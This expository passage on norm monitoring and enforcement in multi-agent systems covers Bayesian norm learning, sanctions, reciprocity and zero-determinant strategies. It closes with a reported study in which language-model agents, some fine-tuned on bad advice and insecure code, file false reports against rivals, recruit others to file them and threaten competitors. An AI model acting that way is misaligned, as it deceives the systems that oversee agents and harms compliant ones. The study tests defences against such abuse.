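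A committee does not solve this problem, because its accuracy comes from members making separate mistakes. Ten people who read the same article can each form their own judgement, but ten robots that want to know how much S lost all have to rely on S's report or on the same estimate. If that source is wrong 10% of the time, so is the committee. Peer prediction cannot correct this shared error, because it gives members tokens for agreeing with one another.

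The timing is also different. A website can hold a post until someone has checked it, and discard it if it is bad. To stop a harmful crossing the same way, the checker would have to know R's planned route and S's utilities before R set off.

The reward for checkers is also harder to set. Paying 1/b tokens works if b, the frequency of violations, is stable, but under an interaction-based norm b can change whenever utilities do. If b falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the reward stays at 5 tokens, checkers earn only half a token per check on average, and agents may stop volunteering. The operator would have to keep estimating b and adjusting the reward.

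Splitting the task saves most of the scheme. Before each crossing, R and S sign and publish their reported utilities, and the norm requires R to choose the option with the highest reported total. A checker compares R's route with the published numbers. Anyone can quickly repeat the addition, so the checker can prove a violation, and the results for provable violations apply again. But the norm that the agents are monitoring is now an action restriction, since the reports determine what R may do. The operator must separately address whether the reports are true, using charges, audits or some observable proxy for S's losses.

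### How newcomers learn the rules

A newcomer to an open system has to work out the norms from others' behaviour before it can keep them or help to monitor them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan, proposes that a newcomer should assume that most agents follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own goals. The newcomer can then treat each action as evidence for or against a possible norm.

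Suppose a newcomer, T, thinks there is a 10% chance that the building bans the direct route in the morning. It expects R to make the detour 90% of the time if there is a ban. Without one, R would have little reason to do so, and T puts the probability at 5%. If T sees R make the detour once, the probability of a ban rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67.

After a second detour, it is 0.97. T learns this quickly because R gives up something it wants by taking the detour. If the detour were also the fastest route, R would take it with or without a ban, and T would learn nothing from watching R.

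Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents learned obligations and prohibitions in this way, including norms for managing shared resources. Agents that began with different ideas about the norms could also come to agree on them, because each learned from the others' compliance.

An interaction-based norm would be harder for T to learn. On ordinary days, the sum rule and a ban on the direct route in the morning lead R to the same choices. To tell them apart, T would have to see a morning when S did not mind the noise, and know that S did not mind. If T settles on the ban, its behaviour will look correct until S's preferences change.

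## Making agents keep the norm

An agent that knows the norm still needs a reason to keep it. In the morning, the sum rule requires the courier R to make the detour, which is worth 7 to it, although the direct route is worth 10. R therefore gains 3 by breaking the norm. If a monitor catches a breach with probability p and the sanction costs R an amount s, a self-interested R complies only if

p × s > 3.

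With p = 0.3, the sanction has to exceed 10, which is everything R gets from the direct route.

Mistakes by the monitor raise the sanction needed. If the monitor also accuses a compliant R with probability 0.1, complying lowers the risk of a sanction by only 0.2, so the sanction has to exceed 15. A compliant R then loses at least 1.5 per crossing on average. This problem will often arise with interaction-based norms, because a loss of utility is harder to prove than a forbidden action.

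A flat fine also gives R no reason to prefer a small breach to a large one. Suppose the building has the strict norm against harm, with waiting as the baseline, and R pays 20 whenever the monitor catches it on either route. At p = 0.3, the average fine is 6 per crossing. In the morning, the direct route is then worth 4 to R, the detour 1 and waiting 3, so R goes directly and S loses 8. If the fine is instead S's loss divided by 0.3, R pays on average exactly what S loses. The direct route is then worth 2 to R, the detour 6 and waiting 3, so R takes the detour and S loses only 1. R still breaks the strict norm, but it behaves as it would with an attitude of 1. The regulator has to estimate S's loss only for the crossings on which it catches R.

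### New names and exclusion

An agent that can change its name for free can escape any fine. If a new registration costs 4, a fine of 11 deters R no more than a fine of 4, because R will abandon its name rather than pay more than 4. At a detection probability of 0.3, registration would have to cost more than 10 for the fine of 11 to deter R.

A fee this high also keeps out honest agents. The detour is worth 4 more to R than waiting, so a fee of just over 10 is worth paying only for a robot that expects to cross at least three times. The operator could refund the fee to agents that leave with a clean record, but a newcomer would still need the money up front. Instead of paying a fee, a newcomer could wait on its first three mornings and so lose 12. Newcomers to the token economy for monitoring bear a similar initial loss, since they start with no tokens.

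Exclusion takes away future crossings instead of money. If an excluded R has to wait every morning, it loses 4 each time compared with making the detour. The threat deters R if 0.3 × 4 × n > 3, where n is the number of further mornings it expects to use the building, so n must be more than 2.5. Exclusion therefore doesn't deter a robot on its last day. It also requires an entry cost, or R will return under a new identity.

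The agents can exclude violators themselves, which suits a system without a central authority. Adrian Perreau de Pinninck, Carles Sierra and Marco Schorlemmer studied this ostracism in networks where an agent can reach its partners only through other agents, who can refuse to let a known violator through. The strength of the punishment depends on how many agents take part. If only half of them shut R out, R loses about half as much, so the threat works only if R expects at least five more mornings. An agent that refuses to deal with R can also lose useful business, so each has a reason to leave the refusing to others.

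### Returning favours

An agent can also enforce a norm by how it treats the other agent. In the courier example, S has no move, so it cannot punish R. Suppose instead that the two take turns, with one crossing each morning while the other works in the office. The one that crosses gives up 3 by making the detour and saves the other 7. Over two mornings, each gets 15 if both always make the detour and 11 if neither does.

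Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action. It won Robert Axelrod's first tournament for programs playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent's partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent gains 3 by breaking the norm but loses 7 the next time the partner crosses. Complying is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another crossing is more than 3/7. The same threshold applies to R's attitude toward S, above which R makes the detour out of concern for S.

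Favours are rarely so evenly matched. In 1996, Sen, in *Reciprocity*, gave the example of A, who spends five minutes collecting B's photographs and then asks for a lift to the airport, which would take B two hours. Tit-for-tat would have B agree, and keep agreeing if A asked again before B needed anything. Sen's agents instead keep a balance for each partner, which is what they have saved through its help minus what they have spent on helping it. They agree to a request with probability

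1 / (1 + exp((cost − β × average cost − balance) / τ)),

where the average cost is that of the agent's own tasks, β sets how willing it is to help at the start, and τ sets how sharply its willingness falls as the cost rises. Suppose β × average cost is 2 and τ is 0.75. A stranger's request that costs 2 has an even chance of success, and one that costs 3 has a 21% chance. If the stranger has already done the agent favours worth 2, the chance rises to 79%. Some first requests succeed by luck, so nobody has to wait for somebody else to begin.

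Sen tested the rule on simulated couriers that could carry one another's packets when they were going the same way. The couriers delivered their packets almost as efficiently as possible and shared the work fairly. But Sen assumes agents can recognise one another. If an agent in debt can return under a new name, its balance resets to zero and its next small request again has an even chance of being accepted.

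Damer applies reciprocity to attitudes by having each agent aim for an attitude 0.1 above its estimate of the other's. Two agents that both start at 0 could otherwise stay there forever. With a margin of 0.1, they need ten correct estimates to reach 1. In tests, pairs of these agents learned to cooperate even though each was estimating an attitude that kept changing. They learned sooner with a larger margin.

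A selfish opponent can ignore these advances and still do slightly better than it would against an indifferent agent. It can do even better by being generous only in games with small stakes, because a choice shows the rate at which an agent trades its own payoff for the other's, but not how much it would give up when more is at stake. Giving up 0.09 so that the other agent gains 0.1 is evidence of an attitude of at least 0.9, and so is giving up 9 so that it gains 10.

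### Enforcing a ratio

Damer designed the Gift Exchange game to isolate the question of how much generosity an agent should insist on. Two agents take turns choosing a point on a circle of radius 1, where one coordinate is the chooser's payoff and the other is its partner's. The chooser can keep 1 and give nothing, or keep 0.98 and give 0.2, so it gives up very little to make a small gift. The total payoff is highest when each agent gets about 0.71. The chooser can also punish its partner, for instance by keeping 0.78 and taking 0.62 from it.

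A ratio-enforcing agent sets a threshold h. If its partner gives it at least h, the agent keeps h and gives √(1 − h²). If the partner gives less, the agent responds so that their payoffs over the two moves are in the ratio h to √(1 − h²). The table gives average payoffs per move, with the enforcer's first.

| Threshold | Partner gives the threshold | Partner gives nothing | Response to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
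| 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.50 | Gives nothing |
| 0.90 | 0.90, 0.44 | 0.39, 0.19 | Takes 0.62 |

In both rows the partner does better by giving what the enforcer demands, so a partner that learns from experience will eventually do so. Damer proves that if the partner's average payoff approaches the best it could get against the enforcer, the enforcer's average payoff approaches h. The method does not favour a fair threshold, but as h approaches 1, the reward for complying shrinks towards zero and the partner takes longer to find it.

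An enforcer that expects the game to end soon should therefore ask for less. Damer used a computer search to find the best strategies against a learning partner. When Damer discounted future payoffs as if the game had a 25% chance of ending after each move, the partner could earn up to about 1 over two moves against those strategies. With a 0.1% chance, it could earn only about 0.5. An even split would have given it 1.41.

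Two enforcers that both demand 0.9 cannot both get it, and they may punish each other until both average zero. To avoid this, Damer's agent starts with a high threshold and lowers it as its partner's losses grow. A loss is the difference between what the partner got and the most it could have got against the current threshold, so the partner can lower the threshold only by giving up some of its own payoff. The agent also gives slightly more than its threshold requires, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These extra amounts eventually become negligible, but their sum grows without limit, so two agents with compatible thresholds will eventually meet each other's thresholds, however late they become compatible.

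### Zero-determinant strategies

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player X can fix a relation between its own score and that of its opponent Y in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. X cooperates with probability p₁ if both cooperated in the last round, p₂ if only X did, p₃ if only Y did, and p₄ if neither did. Let v₁ to v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds that end in each of these four ways.

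X cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. The same share can be worked out from what happened a round earlier, as p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0,

which is true whatever Y does. Now suppose X chooses its probabilities so that, for each outcome, the number multiplying v equals α × X's payoff + β × Y's payoff + γ. The sum then becomes a statement about the players' average scores:

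α × X's score + β × Y's score + γ = 0.

Y can change where the scores fall on this line, but not the line itself. Press and Dyson derive the same result from a determinant that X can make equal to zero, which is why these strategies are called zero-determinant. Press and Dyson also prove that Y gains nothing by remembering more rounds than X does.

For example, suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and X wants its gain over mutual defection to be three times Y's. This requires (X's score − 1) − 3 × (Y's score − 1) = 0. X calculates the left-hand side for each outcome and divides by 26, which is large enough to turn the results into valid probabilities.

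| Last round | X's gain, Y's gain | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | Divided by 26 | X cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2, 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 22/26 |
| Only X cooperated | −1, 4 | −13 | −13/26 | 13/26 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4, −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top two rows, X adds 1 to the number in the fourth column to get its probability, because the equation contains p₁ − 1 and p₂ − 1. If Y always defects, X soon defects every time and both get 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Y then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 and X averages 3.73, which are 0.91 and 2.73 more than they get if Y always defects. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, although X gains three times as much from it. With a factor of 1 instead of 3, the method can produce tit-for-tat, which gives both players the same average.

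X can also fix Y's score at any value from 1 to 3. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Y averages 2 whatever it does. X could use this strategy to keep a norm that guarantees Y a baseline of 2, without predicting what Y will do. But because Y's behaviour doesn't affect its own score, Y has no reason to cooperate.

In Press and Dyson's simulations, players that improved their own scores by small steps always ended up giving an extortionate X its maximum score. With an extortion factor of 5, X got 3.94 and the other player 1.59. A player that understands what X is doing might refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, in the hope that X will demand less. People do not seem to keep this up for long. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and the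 players knew that their opponent was a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

Ueda and Tanaka (2020), in *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, prove that when two players both use such strategies, the relations they impose never contradict each other. The outcome can still be poor. If X and Y each insist on three times the other's gain, the only solution is that both gain nothing and get 1. The strategies also depend on many rounds with the same partner and on knowing its payoffs, so they have little effect on a visitor that crosses the building once.

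### Exploitation and internalised norms

Reciprocity can support unequal treatment as well as fair treatment. The economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan showed that many kinds of reciprocal preference can survive evolutionary pressure, and suggested that fewer would survive in competition with one another. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, let them compete in simulated populations, and one result was a hierarchy in which some cooperators exploited others.

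A norm needs less outside enforcement if agents internalise it, that is, come to value keeping it for its own sake. If keeping the sum rule is itself worth more than 3 to R, R makes the detour in the morning even when nobody is watching. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* (2020) simulates how this might develop. Agents fight for rank and also do communal work that benefits everyone. When deciding whether to work, they consider how much of the benefit they are likely to keep after later encounters.

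Without limits on differences in rank, most agents ended up near the bottom, a few at the top exploited them, and no agent internalised the norm of contributing. With limits, the population still split into an upper and a lower class, but agents changed places more often, many internalised the norm, and a large share cooperated. In this model, internalisation depended on conditions that limited exploitation, so it could not replace them. In an open system, it also depends on each agent's owner, who decides what the agent values.

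### Enforcement among language-model agents

The strategies so far assume agents with fixed payoffs that calculate or learn their best response. Agents built on language models may behave differently, because their training and instructions shape what they do. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when such agents police one another. They built three environments, each of which ran for 15 rounds:

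- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents post advertisements and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. The norms prohibit deceptive claims and discriminatory content, among other things.
- In the chatbot market, 16 to 64 agents answer users' requests in pairs, and the answer that more simulated users prefer wins. The norms prohibit harmful content and violations of privacy.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish and can collapse if they catch too many. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

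Any agent could report another to the platform, and agents the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the run. Half of the agents were "good" and half "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They made others by instructing the model to win at all costs, sometimes with a hint or an explicit order to misuse the reports. A stronger language model judged which agents had actually broken the norms, and a more expensive check agreed with it on 81–89% of agents.

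The simplest mechanism removed every agent that anyone reported. The bad agents broke the norms more often, as expected. In the marketing and chatbot environments, those trained on bad advice and insecure code also filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. The mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some of the bad agents wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a rival, and a few tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened their competitors.

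In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most when agents that overfish are removed. Agents told to win at all costs were less selective about whom they reported, and their false reports emptied the fishery within three rounds.

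Ye and Steinhardt then compared four improvements. *Checked* has a small language model examine each report before the platform removes anyone. *Backfire* also removes the reporter if the check fails, which deters false reports but punishes an honest mistake as severely as a lie. *RepVote* gives each agent a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that passed a check and f the number that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the platform checks the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. A habitual liar's reports therefore lose their effect, and the platform pays for fewer checks.

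A liar can protect its reputation under RepVote by mixing in true reports. After ten true and ten false reports, its reputation is still 0.52. *EscRepVote* prevents this by making each failed report count more than the last. The first adds k to the denominator instead of 1, the second adds 2k, the third 3k, and so on. With k = 3, the same twenty reports leave a reputation of 0.07.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed over the rounds. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. They ran twelve combinations of environment and type of bad agent, with eight repetitions each. The table's three middle columns show results for the bad agents made by training.

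| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest and highest of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74, 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92, 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72, 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25, 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77, 4.47 |

No mechanism was best in every case. Backfire did very well against agents with explicit orders to abuse the reports, because those agents soon got themselves removed, but it did worse than chance in one case. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve cases, and in eight it used less computation for checks than Checked did. A designer who does not know what kind of agents will arrive has good reason to prefer EscRepVote. Ye and Steinhardt conclude from the comparison that mechanisms should judge agents on their record rather than on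 single reports, and should increase penalties with repetition.

The norms in these experiments restrict actions. Some of them mention effects, such as harmful content or sustainable fishing, but the checker decides by reading what the agent wrote or did and never has to find out how much utility anyone lost. The experiments therefore do not show that the same mechanisms would protect an interaction-based norm. They might not, because the escalating penalty that defeats liars also makes the platform discount honest victims' complaints when checks are unreliable. Suppose S truthfully reports its losses 100 times, but 30 of the reports fail the check because the losses are hard to verify. Under EscRepVote with k = 3, S's reputation falls to 0.05, and the platform all but ignores its complaints. Even if only ten fail, its reputation falls to 0.36, about half that of a stranger.

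The populations were also closed, since no agents joined and those the platform removed could not return. In an open system, a liar with a reputation of 0.07 could come back under a new name and start again at 2/3. EscRepVote would then need an entry cost or a lower starting reputation, and either would make it harder for newcomers to report real violations. Ye and Steinhardt leave changing populations to future work.

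### When punishment is itself a harm

A sanction lowers somebody's utility, so an agent that imposes one may break the norm it is defending. If the baseline is that nobody punishes R, the strict norm forbids every fine, and the proportional norm forbids any fine that lowers R's utility by more than it raises the punisher's.

Whether exclusion satisfies the sum rule depends on what R would do if the others let it back in. Excluding R makes it wait, for a morning total of 12, which is better than the 11 from the direct route but worse than the 15 from a detour. Once R has crossed, a fine cannot undo S's loss. A fine that costs R 11 and benefits nobody only lowers the total further. An agent that applied the sum rule to that one decision would never impose the fine, so R could ignore the threat. The fine is justified only if the agent counts its effect on later crossings. Each breach lowers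 the total by 4, so the fine has to prevent at least three later breaches.

Changing the baseline only partly helps. If the baseline is the 7 R would have got by complying, then taking back the 3 it gained by violating the norm harms nobody. But if the chance of being caught is 0.3, the sanction must exceed 10 to deter R, and a sanction that large leaves R more than 7 below the baseline.

Withholding a benefit is easier to defend than causing a loss. In the Gift Exchange game, an enforcer with a threshold of 0.71 returns whatever its partner gave, up to 0.71. Measured against a baseline of no exchange, it never harms a partner that has not harmed it first. An enforcer with a threshold of 0.9 takes 0.62 from a partner that merely gave nothing, which breaks the strict norm. Withholding can still break a norm that requires a certain attitude toward others. If every agent must give every other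 agent a weight of 0.5, Damer's reciprocating agent breaks the norm when it gives a selfish opponent only 0.1. The designer could instead require agents to match the weight they receive, up to 0.5, but then two compliant agents that underestimate each other's weights could both withdraw their concern.

The most practical solution is probably to exempt sanctions from the interaction-based norm and govern them by an action restriction instead. The restriction would specify who may impose a sanction, for what kind of breach, and up to what amount. Anyone can check whether a fine was within the limit, even if nobody can be sure how much S lost.
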